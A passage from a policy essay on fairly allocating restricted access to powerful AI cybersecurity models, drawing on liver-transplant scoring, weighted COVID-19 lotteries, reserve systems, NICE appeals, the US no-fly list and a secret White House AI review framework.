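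Even an honest auction measures only what access is worth to the bidder. A bank would pay a lot to protect itself, but a volunteer whose code runs in thousands of banks may lose almost nothing when someone attacks those banks. A criminal who had passed the vetting might outbid both. Auctions make more sense for dividing spare computing time among users the allocator has already approved.

### Ranking by score: the US liver list

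Ranking can take account of people other than the applicant. The choice of ranking criteria matters a great deal, as the US system for allocating donated livers shows. *Update on Organ Allocation and Liver Transplantation* (Sandhu and Goldberg, 2025) describes early rules that put patients in intensive care first, then others in hospital, then those at home, and also gave priority for longer waits. Some hospitals set up intensive care units solely to get livers sooner, and some patients joined the list far too early in order to build up waiting time.

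*Gaming the Liver Transplant Market* (Snyder, 2010) cites allegations that University of Illinois patients officially in intensive care spent weekends at home, and that one was out at dinner when a liver became available. Medicare fined the university $2 million. Even without gaming, waiting time was a poor criterion because it did not predict who would die on the list.

In 2002 the national transplant network largely replaced waiting time with the Model for End-Stage Liver Disease (MELD), a score that estimates how likely a patient is to die within 90 days without a transplant (Durkin, Kaplan and Bittermann, 2020, *T2 Hepatocellular Carcinoma Exception Policies That Prolong Waiting Time*). The measurements it uses, such as creatinine (a sign of kidney function), are harder to manipulate than admission to intensive care.

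*Results of the first year of the new liver allocation plan* (2004) compared the years before and after the plan took effect. New registrations fell by 12%, most sharply among patients with low scores, who no longer gained by joining the list early. The transplant rate rose by 10.2%, but some of that rise may reflect a shorter list, because the study measured transplants against the time patients spent waiting. The death rate on the list fell by 3.5%, which could have been chance (P = 0.076), and early survival after transplants did not change.

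Snyder found that the use of intensive care fell most sharply where several transplant centres competed, but there was no evidence that the earlier gaming had diverted livers from the sickest patients. Each centre seems to have used intensive care to move its own sickest patients up the list, so the manipulation largely cancelled out, though the hospitals still paid for the beds. Similarly, if every security firm bought the same certificate to improve its score, they could all spend money without changing the ranking.

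MELD could give women up to 2.4 fewer points than men with similar kidney function because creatinine levels differ between the sexes. The network did not adopt a corrected version until July 2023, and within three months women's transplant rates had risen significantly.

MELD also underestimates the danger from liver cancer, so doctors can apply for exception points, and 20–25% of recipients have received them for liver cancer. The points overcorrected, giving these patients more transplants even though they were less likely to die waiting. *Fair is fair* cites a study of nearly 79,000 patients in which exceptions were most common in the regions where livers were least scarce. The network now makes cancer patients wait six months for the points. Since May 2019, it has set their score three points below the median score at transplant in their area, according to *Shrinking Giants*.

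Germany adopted MELD in 2006. *Experience Since MELD Implementation* reports that deaths on one centre's waiting list fell from 18% to 10% within a year. But *The Effects of MELD-Based Liver Allocation on Patient Survival* found that five-year survival after a transplant at Berlin's Charité hospital fell from 79.9% in 2005 to 60.3% in 2012, while the average MELD score at transplant rose from 15.8 to 20.1. The hospital's yearly transplants fell from 139 to 68 as well, so MELD was probably not the only cause of the lower survival. Still, a rule that puts the sickest first will select some patients who are too ill to benefit for long. An AI allocator that ranked utilities purely by vulnerability would have the same problem, since the most vulnerable utilities may have nobody to repair the flaws a model finds.

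An allocator would also have much less evidence than a transplant network, which can check its predictions against thousands of deaths. Whichever factors it scores, it can estimate benefit and risk only roughly, so the difference in score between the tenth and eleventh applicants may be meaningless.

### Lotteries

When applicants are too close to rank, an allocator can draw lots. *Lottery or Triage* notes that health services have rarely done so, although Oregon once used a lottery to allocate places in Medicaid. It also cites an influential article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that recommended random selection over first come, first served for COVID-19 patients with similar prognoses. Applicants could game a lottery by entering several times, for example through subsidiaries, so the allocator has to know who owns each applicant.

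A lottery can also show whether access does any good. The University of Pittsburgh's *Mitigating Inequities with a Weighted Lottery to Allocate Scarce COVID-19 Medications* points out that random allocation creates a natural experiment, because the winners and losers should otherwise be alike. If an AI company drew 100 winners from 200 equally qualified water companies, it could compare how many serious flaws remained in each group six months later. That comparison would be much better evidence of protection than a count of flaws found by partners the company chose.

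A plain lottery ignores every difference between the people in it. A weighted lottery gives everyone a chance but gives some people a better one. The University of Pittsburgh's *Model Hospital Policy for Fair Allocation of Scarce Medications to Treat COVID-19* (2020) started by dividing the number of courses of a drug by the number of eligible patients. It then raised or lowered each patient's chance:

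| Patient | Multiplier | Chance with 25 courses for 100 patients |
|---|---|---|
| General population | 1 | 25% |
| Lives in a disadvantaged area | 1.25 | 31.25% |
| Essential worker | 1.25 | 31.25% |
| Essential worker from a disadvantaged area | 1.5 | 37.5% |
| Likely to die within a year from another condition | 0.5 | 12.5% |
| Likely to die within a year, and either an essential worker or from a disadvantaged area | 0.75 | 18.75% |

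Essential workers included bus drivers and grocery clerks as well as nurses. The policy gave them priority because they kept society running and faced extra risk, not because their lives were worth more. A separate team ran the lottery so that doctors would not have to choose among their own patients, and the team did not see patients' names, ages or race. More than 300 patients went through the process for remdesivir, and Pennsylvania later recommended the system statewide.

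The general chance has to be adjusted for the multipliers. Suppose 50 of the 100 patients have a multiplier of 1, 40 have 1.25 and 10 have 0.5. The multipliers add up to 105, so the lottery would award 26.25 courses on average when the hospital has only 25. Dividing the 25 courses by 105 instead of 100 corrects this by lowering the general chance from 25% to 23.8%.

Pittsburgh's health system ran another weighted lottery in December 2021, for an antibody treatment that protected people with weak immune systems from COVID-19. It had 450 courses and more than 200,000 potentially eligible patients, according to *Weighted Lottery to Equitably Allocate Scarce Supply of COVID-19 Monoclonal Antibody* (McCreary, Essien and colleagues, 2023). The organisers rejected first come, first served and referral by doctors because they expected both to widen existing inequalities. They limited the lottery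 to the 10,834 patients at highest risk, whom they identified from medical records, and entered those from disadvantaged neighbourhoods twice. Patients from these neighbourhoods made up 16.6% of the pool and 29.1% of the winners.

However, only 125 of the 450 winners got the treatment, while 181 declined it and 86 did not respond to repeated calls. The double entries had raised the share of Black patients among the winners to 9.1%, from the 7.1% expected in an unweighted draw, but only 3 of the 41 Black winners were treated, compared with 118 of the 402 white winners. This gap arose even though the organisers had arranged transport and explanations in plain language. Anyone allocating AI access through a draw that favours small defenders should therefore check whether the winners use the model.

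### Reserved places

A lottery leaves the make-up of the admitted group partly to chance, and ranking applicants can shut a group out altogether. New York and Minnesota considered giving health workers priority for ventilators in a pandemic but dropped the idea, partly because health workers might have taken every ventilator in some places. *Fair Allocation of Vaccines, Ventilators and Antiviral Treatments* (Pathak, Sönmez and colleagues, 2020) attributes this problem to using one ranking for every unit. It proposes a reserve system, which divides the supply into categories, sets the size of each, and gives each its own order of priority. A state could then give health workers priority for a fifth of its ventilators and ignore occupation for the rest.

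Tennessee became the first state to adopt such a system for COVID-19 vaccines, in October 2020. It set aside 10% for areas at high risk from the virus and later cut this to 5%. Massachusetts reserved 20% for hard-hit communities, and California 40% for the most disadvantaged quarter of its communities. By May 2021 more than a dozen states and other jurisdictions had reserves. Pathak and his co-authors had promoted the idea to several of them. Its spread is evidence that officials found it workable, but doesn't show whether it saved lives.

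A reserve can have no effect, depending on the order in which the allocator fills the places. Suppose a company has ten places for an AI model, six open to everyone and four reserved for open-source maintainers. It ranks twelve qualified applicants, and the maintainers come 3rd, 6th, 9th, 10th, 11th and 12th.

| Method | Open places go to | Reserved places go to | Maintainers admitted | Refused |
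|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking alone | 1–10 | None | 4 | 11, 12 |
| Reserved places first | 1, 2, 4, 5, 7, 8 | 3, 6, 9, 10 | 4 | 11, 12 |
| Open places first | 1–6 | 9, 10, 11, 12 | 6 | 7, 8 |

If the company fills the reserved places first, the best-ranked maintainers take them, including two who would have won open places. The company then admits the same people as it would with no reserve. If it fills the open places first, those two maintainers win open places on rank, and four others take the reserved places. The 7th and 8th applicants then lose out to people ranked below them.

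Filling reserved places first guarantees a group a minimum number of places, which matters only if the group would otherwise get fewer. Filling them last adds the reserved places to those the group wins in open competition. *Reserve System Design for Allocation of Scarce Medical Resources in a Pandemic* (Pathak, Persad and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with 100 intensive care beds, 20 of them reserved for essential medical staff. The staff get 40 beds if the hospital fills the reserve first, the same as with no reserve, and 52 if it fills the reserve last.

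During the pandemic, states used both methods. Massachusetts gave its hard-hit communities extra doses. In January 2021, Pennsylvania required providers to reserve 10% of their vaccine, as a minimum guarantee, for health workers who did not belong to a hospital system. Pathak and colleagues warn that people who adopt reserves often don't understand how they work, and that the results have occasionally been the opposite of what they intended.

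More categories make the effects harder to predict. Pathak and colleagues proved that filling a group's reserved places later never reduces the number of places the group gets, as long as there are at most five categories, including the open one, and nobody belongs to more than one preferred group. The proof assumes that all categories share an underlying ranking and that unclaimed places can go to others. With six categories, they constructed a case in which a group gained from having its reserved places filled earlier.

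An allocator that announces only "four places for maintainers" has therefore left out part of its policy. It should also publish in advance the order in which it will fill places, because if it chooses the order after ranking the applicants, it can decide whether two more maintainers get in. It can also publish the rank of the last person admitted in each category, so that refused applicants can check the result against their own rank.

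### Partner lists, seat caps and backlogs

Anthropic has mostly avoided open competition for places in Project Glasswing by choosing partners in stages. *Implementation of an Approach to Equitable Allocation of SARS-CoV-2 Monoclonal Antibodies* recommends a similar approach for scarce drugs, with eligibility defined narrowly enough to match the supply, then relaxed as the supply grows. This works well if the allocator sets the criteria before looking at the candidates. Otherwise it can choose criteria that include the organisations it prefers.

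In June Anthropic said it would next prioritise essential infrastructure providers, maintainers of critical open-source software, and safety testers. It did not rank these groups or reserve a share of the places for any of them.

The user limits in Anthropic's upper tiers restrict how many people at each organisation can use a model, but not how many organisations can join. Anthropic advises organisations to give Specialized Access only to people whose work the Red Team tier still blocks, which is a sensible test of need. Large companies may be able to get around the limits, though, because Anthropic's rules leave open whether a company's separate accounts share one limit.

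High demand has created a backlog of applications for Red Team Access, and Anthropic's rules do not give the order in which it reviews them. If it reviews them as they arrive, early applicants have an advantage. Firms whose evidence is easy to check also get an answer sooner. Repeat applications may lengthen the wait for everyone else, although interim access to a lower tier makes waiting less harmful.

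Anthropic could make the queue fairer by changing how it allocates reviewers' time. For example, it could put each week's applications in random order, so that nobody gains by applying a few hours earlier, and reserve two of every ten reviews for small organisations. Shortening the average wait would still require more reviewers or simpler checks.

Partner programmes have good reason to reserve places for small defenders too. A ranking by the number of people affected will nearly always put them last, even where access would reduce their risk the most. The main objection is that small organisations may protect a powerful model less well, so criminals could steal access to it. A reserve should therefore not lower the safety standard, and if too few small defenders qualify, the unfilled places should go to other applicants. Massachusetts similarly released unclaimed antibody doses from its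 20% reserve to other eligible patients.

Whether the reserved or the open places are filled first would matter little for small utilities. If none of them ranks high enough to win an open place, a reserve of 30 places admits 30 of them in either order, so the important decision is the size of the reserve. The order matters much more for open-source maintainers, because some of them look after code that runs almost everywhere and would win open places on rank. A minimum guarantee might then do nothing for the less prominent maintainers, so an allocator that wants to reach them should fill the open places first.

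Reserved places also give applicants a reason to claim they belong to the favoured group. A large vendor could apply through a small subsidiary, or pay an employee to make minor changes to an open-source project and call them a maintainer. The allocator can guard against this by counting the parent company's staff as well as the applicant's, and by checking a project's public records to see who has been reviewing and releasing its code.

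## What must be made public, and what may stay secret

Daniels and Sabin's publicity condition calls for decisions and the reasons for them to be public. If an applicant ranked 7th for ten places is rejected while four lower-ranked maintainers get in, the applicant can find out why only if the allocator publishes the order in which it filled its reserved places. The condition covers several kinds of information, and some are much safer to publish than others. A list of acceptable certificates may help a few impostors, but a list of everyone who holds a powerful hacking tool could help anyone who wants to steal it.

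### Five layers of publicity

An allocator can publish five layers of information, and each lets outsiders check something different:

- The existence of a restriction. People can ask whether it is justified and when it will end. If a developer weakened a model's answers without telling anyone, honest users might not know there was anything to apply for.
- The criteria. Applicants can judge their chances, and outsiders can check whether each criterion is relevant, as federal officials did with Oregon's rule on liver transplants.
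- The reasons in each case. A refused applicant can spot a mistake, such as a reviewer confusing two companies with similar names.
- The evidence behind the reasons. Outsiders can check whether the reasons are true, including the claim that the model is dangerous enough to restrict.
- Statistics on outcomes. These can reveal patterns that no single decision would show.

OpenAI announced that it had approved 2,000 organisations and workspaces for Daybreak, but outsiders cannot interpret that figure without knowing whether, say, 2,200 or 20,000 applied. If an allocator also disclosed that it approved 90% of large companies and 30% of small ones, that would not prove bias, because the small companies might have weaker security. But it would give outsiders a reason to ask about small companies that had supplied the same evidence as large ones.

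Removal figures also help outsiders check an allocator's claims. If an allocator approved 2,000 applicants and later expelled four for misuse, at least 1 in 500 misused the model. An allocator that claimed to refuse anyone with a chance of misuse above 1 in 1,000 would then have to explain what had gone wrong. Statistics can expose individuals in small groups, such as a country with only one applicant, but the allocator can avoid this by combining groups.

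### The duty to explain in English health law

In 1995 the Cambridge health authority refused to pay for more treatment for a ten-year-old girl with leukaemia, known in court as Child B. She had relapsed after a bone marrow transplant, and her specialists advised against further intensive treatment. Her father found a private doctor willing to try chemotherapy for about £15,000 and, if that worked, a second transplant for about £60,000. The court was given estimates that each stage had a 10–20% chance of success.

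The authority argued that the treatment was not in the girl's interests and would be a poor use of limited money. In the High Court, Mr Justice Laws told it to reconsider. He held that when a child's life was at stake, an authority had to "do more than toll the bell of tight resources" and explain the priorities behind its refusal. The Court of Appeal reversed his decision the same day. Sir Thomas Bingham held that a court could not judge how best to divide a health budget, and that it was unrealistic to expect the authority to show in court where else the money would go. An anonymous donor then paid for private treatment, but the girl, Jaymee Bowen, died in May 1996.

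Bingham had good reason to keep judges from dividing budgets, but an authority can explain its priorities without letting a judge decide them. The Cambridge authority could have done so in a few lines. The transplant would go ahead only if the chemotherapy worked, so the expected cost was between £21,000 and £27,000. The chance that both stages would succeed was between 1% and 4%, so the authority would have been paying between £675,000 and £2.1 million for each success. The girl's father might still have rejected this reasoning, but he would have known what he needed to dispute.

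Later courts looked harder at the reasons health bodies gave. In 2006 the Court of Appeal struck down the policy of Swindon's local health trust on Herceptin. The trust had said that cost was not a factor and that it would pay for the drug only in exceptional cases, but it could not explain what would make one eligible woman's case exceptional. Publishing a criterion like this does little good, because nobody can tell who meets it.

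In *Eisai v NICE* (2008), the Court of Appeal held that fairness required NICE to give a drug company a working version of the economic model behind its advice. NICE had advised the health service to stop prescribing donepezil, which Eisai sold, to new patients with mild Alzheimer's disease. It gave Eisai a read-only copy of the model's spreadsheet, so the company could read the calculation but could not see how changing an assumption affected the result. NICE thought this was enough and worried that releasing a working version would add time and cost. The court disagreed because Eisai could not properly test the model without one. It also thought that NICE's unusual openness in other respects made this refusal stand out more.

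The ruling did not establish that NICE's conclusion was wrong. NICE recommended the drug for mild disease in 2011, but by then it had new evidence as well as a new model.

An AI allocator that scored applicants with a formula could not safely give them a working copy of it, as a strict reading of *Eisai* would require. The copy could help an honest applicant find an error, but it would also let an impostor test false histories until one scored high enough. The allocator could instead give the copy to independent reviewers.

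NICE has a version of this arrangement, because companies often require the discounts they give the health service to stay confidential. Many countries set their drug prices by looking at prices elsewhere, so a company that openly sold a drug cheaply in England might have to cut its price abroad.

NICE often has to hide a drug's cost per QALY as well as its discount. Suppose a new drug has a list price of £80,000, the alternative costs £10,000, and the new drug produces two more QALYs. At the list price, each extra QALY costs £35,000. If NICE announced that the cost at the discounted price was £25,000 per QALY, anyone could work out that the health service was paying £60,000 for the drug, a discount of 25%. NICE therefore often reports only whether the cost per QALY was within its acceptable range.

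The new drug's manufacturer may not know the discount on the alternative either, so it can't reproduce the result that decides its case. Independent academic groups rerun the calculation for NICE using the confidential prices. Patients benefit if secrecy gets them a drug that the health service would otherwise refuse, but they have to trust that the groups and the committee did the calculations correctly.

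### Three arguments for secrecy

Publishing the rules for dangerous AI could cause direct harm. The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* explains that a published review framework could show sophisticated adversaries what officials check and what they miss. But it argues that the government could disclose who conducts a review and the timetable while keeping the tests secret. Three more specific worries need separate answers.

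Publishing the criteria helps honest applicants bring the right documents, but it also helps impostors. In the earlier example, ten of the 5,000 applicants would misuse the model. With secret criteria, 90% of the honest applicants and one of the ten dishonest ones pass. If publication raised the honest pass rate to 98% and let three dishonest applicants through, about 1 in 1,600 of those approved would misuse the model, which is still below a limit of 1 in 1,000. If six got through, the rate would be about 1 in 800, which is above the limit. The allocator can therefore publish its criteria safely only if they are hard to fake, such as a requirement that applicants have a long-running programme that pays outsiders to report flaws.

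A summary that omits fraud-detection methods can reduce this risk. But it can also hide a bad criterion, so someone outside the allocator should compare it with the full rules.

Publishing a threshold can reveal what models are capable of. If a government announced that it restricts any model able to break into a certain kind of network, attackers could infer from each new restriction that such networks were vulnerable. A developer could also train a model to score just below a published threshold. But the case for secrecy is weaker where companies publish the results themselves. OpenAI has already published GPT-6 Cyber's risk rating and test results, so a secret government threshold would conceal little about that model.

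The US government has nevertheless begun to keep more evidence about AI models secret. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which Gizmodo describes as the government's main AI testing unit, used to publish information about models' capabilities. *White House Restricts Public AI Safety Reports Amid Security Concerns* (Mahasenan, 2026) reports that the White House told the center in June to stop publishing its evaluations. The tests continue, but the results stay inside the government. The public therefore has to rely more on developers' own tests, although a developer may want to exaggerate a model's abilities to attract customers or play down its dangers to avoid restrictions.

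Outside experts with security clearances could examine the thresholds and test results, then report publicly whether officials had treated similar models alike. The government decides who gets a clearance, which weakens this remedy. The experts would have to be free to publish a critical conclusion even when they could not publish the details.

Publishing a list of partners makes them targets. A thief who wants to use a restricted model could attack the least secure organisation on the list. Attackers might also learn from a list of power companies scanning their systems for flaws where to look before the repairs are finished. Anthropic named its first Glasswing partners, so it presumably considered that risk acceptable for large technology companies and banks, but the risk would be greater for a small water company.

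An allocator could publish the number of partners in each industry and country immediately, and their names a year later, when better models may have replaced the one they were using. Publishing the names late wouldn't help a security firm that had already lost customers to a favoured rival, but it would let journalists check whether the allocator had favoured its investors or political friends. Knowing that journalists could check later might discourage the allocator from favouritism.

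### Reasons based on secret evidence

The US no-fly list shows how much a government can explain its decisions when its evidence is secret. The list bars people from flying if officials suspect they pose a terrorist threat. For years, people turned away by an airline could file a complaint, but the government would neither confirm nor deny that they were on the list. In *Latif v. Holder*, thirteen Americans argued that this left them unable to defend themselves.

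In June 2014 Judge Anna Brown, of the federal court in Oregon, agreed. Officials needed only a reasonable suspicion to list someone and heard only one side, so the risk of error was high. She ordered the government to tell the plaintiffs whether they were on the list and why, in enough detail for them to reply with their own evidence. She suggested that the government could protect secrets by writing an unclassified summary of its reasons or by disclosing the classified reasons to a lawyer with a security clearance.

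That October, after years in court, the government told seven of the thirteen that they were not on the list. They may never have been on it, or officials may have removed them once required to justify keeping them there. In either case, the government could have told them their status without a lawsuit.

In 2015, the U.S. government changed its procedure for complaints about the No Fly List. After that, Americans who complained could learn whether they were on the list, and could get an unclassified summary of the reasons when officials thought it was safe to provide one. Some plaintiffs objected that the summaries left out too much. In *Kashem v. Barr* (2019), a federal appeals court upheld the procedure as applied to them, without requiring officials to hand over the classified evidence or hold a live hearing.

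A favourable decision given without reasons does little to protect a person from a later unfavourable one, as *FBI v. Fikre* (2024) illustrates. The government had taken Yonas Fikre, an American, off the No Fly List without explaining why he had been on it, then argued that this ended his lawsuit. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed because the government had not shown that it wouldn't put him back on the list for the same conduct.

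A refused AI applicant would probably have a weaker legal claim than these travellers, because the Constitution limits how the government may restrict a citizen's liberty to travel but does not oblige Anthropic to sell anyone a model. The litigation is more useful as evidence of what can practically be disclosed. If officials can give a suspected terrorist an outline of the case against them, an AI company can usually give a security firm an outline of why it was refused. "We could not confirm who controls your company" would help an honest applicant without revealing which database the reviewer had searched.

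The cases also show that a summary may not be enough, because an applicant cannot rebut an informant's false report without knowing that it exists. This problem is likely to matter most for Anthropic's Specialized Access, because the US government takes part in those reviews and may rely on intelligence. A lawyer or technical expert with a security clearance could test such evidence on the applicant's behalf, although the 2015 procedure shows that a government may provide only summaries when the courts allow it.

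### Comparing Anthropic, OpenAI and the White House

Anthropic, OpenAI and the White House have made very different choices about openness.

| Layer | Anthropic's cyber programme | OpenAI's Daybreak | White House framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Public | Public | Public |
| Criteria | Detailed evidence lists | General factors | Unpublished |
| Reasons in each case | No published commitment to explain refusals | Given for some losses of access, but not for failed identity checks | Unpublished |
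| Evidence of danger | Publishes some model tests | Publishes some model tests | Classified tests |
| Outcomes | Number of Glasswing partners | Number of approvals | Withholds partner lists |

Anthropic's evidence lists let applicants see in advance what will count. But Anthropic also warns that meeting the listed requirements does not guarantee approval, so there must be other reasons for refusal. In October Anthropic published five of these:

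- The organisation's main business is not defensive.
- Anthropic cannot confirm who the organisation is or what it does.
- The laws where it operates, or the risk of diversion, could put the capability in someone else's hands.
- It mainly serves military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.
- It does not meet the higher requirements of the tier it applied for.

By early December, Anthropic had dropped this list of five grounds from its main page about the programme. A company that writes software for the police could have guessed in October why Anthropic had refused it, but in December it might supply every document on the evidence list and be refused without knowing why. Anthropic could restore the list and tell each refused applicant which ground applied. This would reveal little to impostors, since all five grounds have already been public.

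OpenAI is more open about some requirements than others. It names two models of security key that individuals cannot use, and it notifies users when they lose access because of a change to their plan or security settings. But if an identity check fails, its support staff cannot "provide details about the checks behind the result". Daybreak is also unavailable in some regions, which the same help page does not name. OpenAI publishes general factors for approval, such as "risk considerations", but an applicant can't tell what would satisfy them, which is much the same problem as with Swindon's exceptional cases.

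OpenAI does better at being open about its own mistakes. It disclosed that a fault in its verification process had affected some individual accounts with Blue access. It withdrew their access, apologised and asked the users to apply again, without guaranteeing that they would get it back. The notice does not include the number of accounts affected, which would have shown how serious the fault was.

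### The unpublished White House framework

Outsiders know little about the White House framework for reviewing advanced models beyond its existence. On 3 August an official confirmed that it was complete. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) notes that Executive Order 14409 classified the tests and the threshold for covered models, but not the framework. The official replied that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

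Some companies saw more, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft and officials took a selected group through the final version on 4 August. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 9 September that officials did not let anyone scan or photograph it, so companies have had to rely largely on memory. One source summed up the definition of a covered model as "you know what I mean". Companies that remember the meeting differently could follow different rules in good faith.

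People briefed on the meetings disclosed some of the contents. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 4 August that the framework applies to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either criterion. It excludes open models. During the government's review, a model must stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it.

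The sources give less detail about who gets access after that. Just Security points out that the executive order never defines a "trusted partner" or specifies how long early access lasts. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether foreign governments could be partners. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* which models the framework covered and whether it prevented developers from sharing them with other governments.

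On 3 August, five senators wrote to the administration about its June restrictions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). They accepted that officials may have had real security concerns, but argued that even a justified restriction can do harm if nobody can predict the next one, because customers and allies may turn to Chinese models instead. They asked for the standards, the legal authority, the officials responsible and the process for companies to rebut a decision, and whether independent experts could take part in testing. They wanted an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary, which would have protected secrets without keeping the whole policy from the public.

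On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other organisations asked President Trump to publish the framework. The signatories included Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute on the right and Public Citizen on the left. They conceded that the government might have to withhold some portions, but wanted the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details made public.

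They also argued that a framework known only to the largest companies could entrench them. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that officials generally left smaller and open-source developers out of the discussions. The harm may be limited for now if the framework does exclude open models and less advanced systems. But a small developer that hopes to build a covered model next year cannot plan for rules it has not seen.

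Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, asked for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request government records. It sued on 1 September after four agencies failed to produce any records. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) seeks the framework's text, the participants, and the process and criteria for granting access, but not the classified tests and thresholds. The group argues that without this information Congress cannot oversee the scheme, courts cannot review it, and excluded companies cannot learn why they were left out.

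The government released 132 pages of records in mid-September, but *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) called the framework only "very partly" revealed. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration later declined to produce the key documents.

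The refusal came on 30 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), the government found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and withheld every page. It did have to supply an index, which describes three kinds of record:

- The framework itself, seven pages long and dated 31 July. The government cited national security, a law on sharing cybersecurity information, and the privacy of its internal deliberations.
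- A seven-page draft of an executive order, which the government identified as the record on its legal authority. It cited the confidentiality of internal and legal advice.
- Twenty-eight records, mostly emails, that told AI companies which trusted partners could have a model before its release. The government cited national security, the cybersecurity law and commercial confidentiality, because the names came from the companies' customer lists.

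The index itself makes a little more information public. The emails run from 25 June to 17 September, so officials were still clearing partners well after the June disputes.

The government has its best case for withholding the partners' names, since publishing them could make the partners targets and reveal a developer's customers to its rivals. It could still publish how many partners it cleared, how many it rejected and which industries they came from. It also has a fair reason to protect its lawyers' advice, but it could name the law it relies on without disclosing the advice.

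Withholding the whole framework is much harder to defend. The companies that must follow it already know its contents, and some of them compete with companies that have not seen it. The national security exemption protects only information that the government has properly classified, and in August the official described the framework as unclassified. Officials may have classified it later, or the official may have been wrong about parts of it. Neither would explain why they could not release anything about deadlines, responsible agencies or how an organisation becomes a trusted partner.

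As of early November, the framework remained secret, and Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's grounds for keeping it secret in the documents it reviewed. A judge in a freedom of information case can read withheld records in private and order the government to release the parts that are safe to publish, which would not take long for a seven-page document.

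## Appeals against refusal and removal

Suppose an AI company refuses a security firm because its reviewers could not confirm who owns the firm. One document might settle the matter, but only if somebody agrees to read it. Daniels and Sabin's appeals condition would give the firm a way to ask. An appeal can do three different things:

- It can correct a mistake about one applicant. The reviewer may have confused two firms with similar names. The rule stays as it is, and somebody applies it properly.
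- It can hear an exceptional case. Anthropic keeps individuals out of its two upper tiers, but a lone researcher who maintains software inside power grids might argue that nobody had such a person in mind when writing the rule.
- It can revise the rule. If hundreds of independent researchers could make the same argument, letting in the one who appealed would be unfair to the others.

One employee can fix a mix-up of names in an afternoon, but only people with authority over a rule can revise it, and they should also hear from those it protects. The English health service handles these tasks separately, with one route for challenging NICE's advice on a drug and another for patients who say the usual policy should not apply to them.

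### How NICE hears appeals

Only "consultees" in an evaluation can appeal against NICE's final draft advice. NICE's *Guide to the technology appraisal and highly specialised technologies appeal process* (2023) lists the consultees, who include the drug's manufacturer, national patient groups, professional bodies and parts of the health service. A patient cannot appeal alone, but a patient group can appeal for everyone with the disease. An AI allocator could also let organisations appeal on behalf of the people they represent. Few independent researchers have the time to contest a company's rule, but an open-source foundation could contest it for all of them.

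Consultees have 15 working days to appeal, and they must show that NICE acted unfairly, exceeded its powers, or made a recommendation that is unreasonable in light of the evidence. NICE's *Making an appeal* says that to be unreasonable, a recommendation has to be "obviously and unarguably wrong, illogical, or 'does not add up'". The appeal panel does not consider new evidence, so anyone who has some must ask NICE to review the guidance instead. NICE therefore needs both appeals and reviews to satisfy Daniels and Sabin's condition, which covers further evidence as well as errors. An AI company would do better to accept new evidence in the appeal itself, because a refused applicant's best evidence will often be a document that the reviewer never saw.

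A non-executive director of NICE first discards appeal points that are unarguable or fall outside the grounds, after giving reasons and allowing ten working days for a reply. The rest go to a panel of five, four of them independent of NICE and none involved in the original advice. The panel includes someone from the health service, someone from the drug industry and a lay member. It aims to hold a hearing within eight weeks of the appeal, and the public can watch online. NICE's *After the appeal* allows another eight weeks or so for the panel to decide and for NICE to consider and publish the decision. If the panel finds a serious fault, it sends the advice back to the committee that wrote it rather than approving the drug itself. The panel's decision is final unless somebody takes NICE to the High Court.

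Appeals against NICE's decisions have become less common. *A Review of the NICE Appeals Process* found that 29% of appraisals published between 2000 and 2010 led to an appeal, and that 41% of those appeals succeeded. Between March 2019 and March 2024, NICE published 416 pieces of guidance and received appeals on 30 (7%), according to its *Changes to appeal period for technology appraisal and highly specialised technologies appeals*. In 23 of those 30 cases, NICE had not recommended the treatment.

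In *The Second Coming of the Nice Appeal Process?*, the consultants Carr and Macaulay (2021) found public information on 39 appeals about single treatments up to December 2020. Panels upheld 38% of these and dismissed 23%, and another 21% were rejected at initial screening. The rest were cancelled or unfinished. Of the successful appeals, 46% had led to a better recommendation by then, or about seven of the original 39. Most appellants therefore did not get the drug approved, although some of them did get a fairer hearing.

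A recent appeal shows the difference. Eisai, the company that won a working copy of NICE's economic model in 2008, makes lecanemab, an infused drug for early Alzheimer's disease. The cost of the infusions strongly affected NICE's calculation, and NHS England's estimate was much higher than Eisai's. Eisai asked more than once how NHS England had reached its figure. It received the explanation four working days before the committee's third meeting, and the committee then adopted NHS England's estimate.

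NICE's representatives told the appeal panel that the document only explained an existing figure, and that the drug would have failed on either side's estimate. The panel still upheld Eisai's complaint, noting in NICE's *Advice on lecanemab for treating mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia* (2026) that the committee had been undecided until it saw the document, and that Eisai had since found errors in it. The panel also upheld a complaint about how the committee had valued the effects on carers.

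The panel was less concerned about a dispute over the price of a genetic test, which NHS England put at £250 and Eisai at £41.10. The price hardly affected the result, so the panel thought the committee had been entitled to accept NHS England's figure without much scrutiny. An AI allocator could likewise judge errors by their effect on the result. An applicant who failed because of a wrong date on a certificate deserves a fresh decision, but not one who would have failed anyway for lacking a background check.

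NICE rejected the drug in June 2025, and the panel heard the appeal the following January, according to Alzheimer Europe's *NICE to reconsider lecanemab and donanemab following successful appeals* (2026). The committee reconsidered the disputed points on 8 July 2026. Three weeks later Eisai was still negotiating a price, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Pharmaceutical companies in talks with NICE about access to Alzheimer's drugs* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber only about three months after GPT-5.6-Cyber, so if an appeal for access to an AI model took as long as NICE's, the model could be obsolete by the time the applicant won. NICE's pace might suit an appeal against a rule, which will probably outlast several models, but it is far too slow for an appeal against a refusal.

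### Exceptional cases and *Rogers v Swindon*

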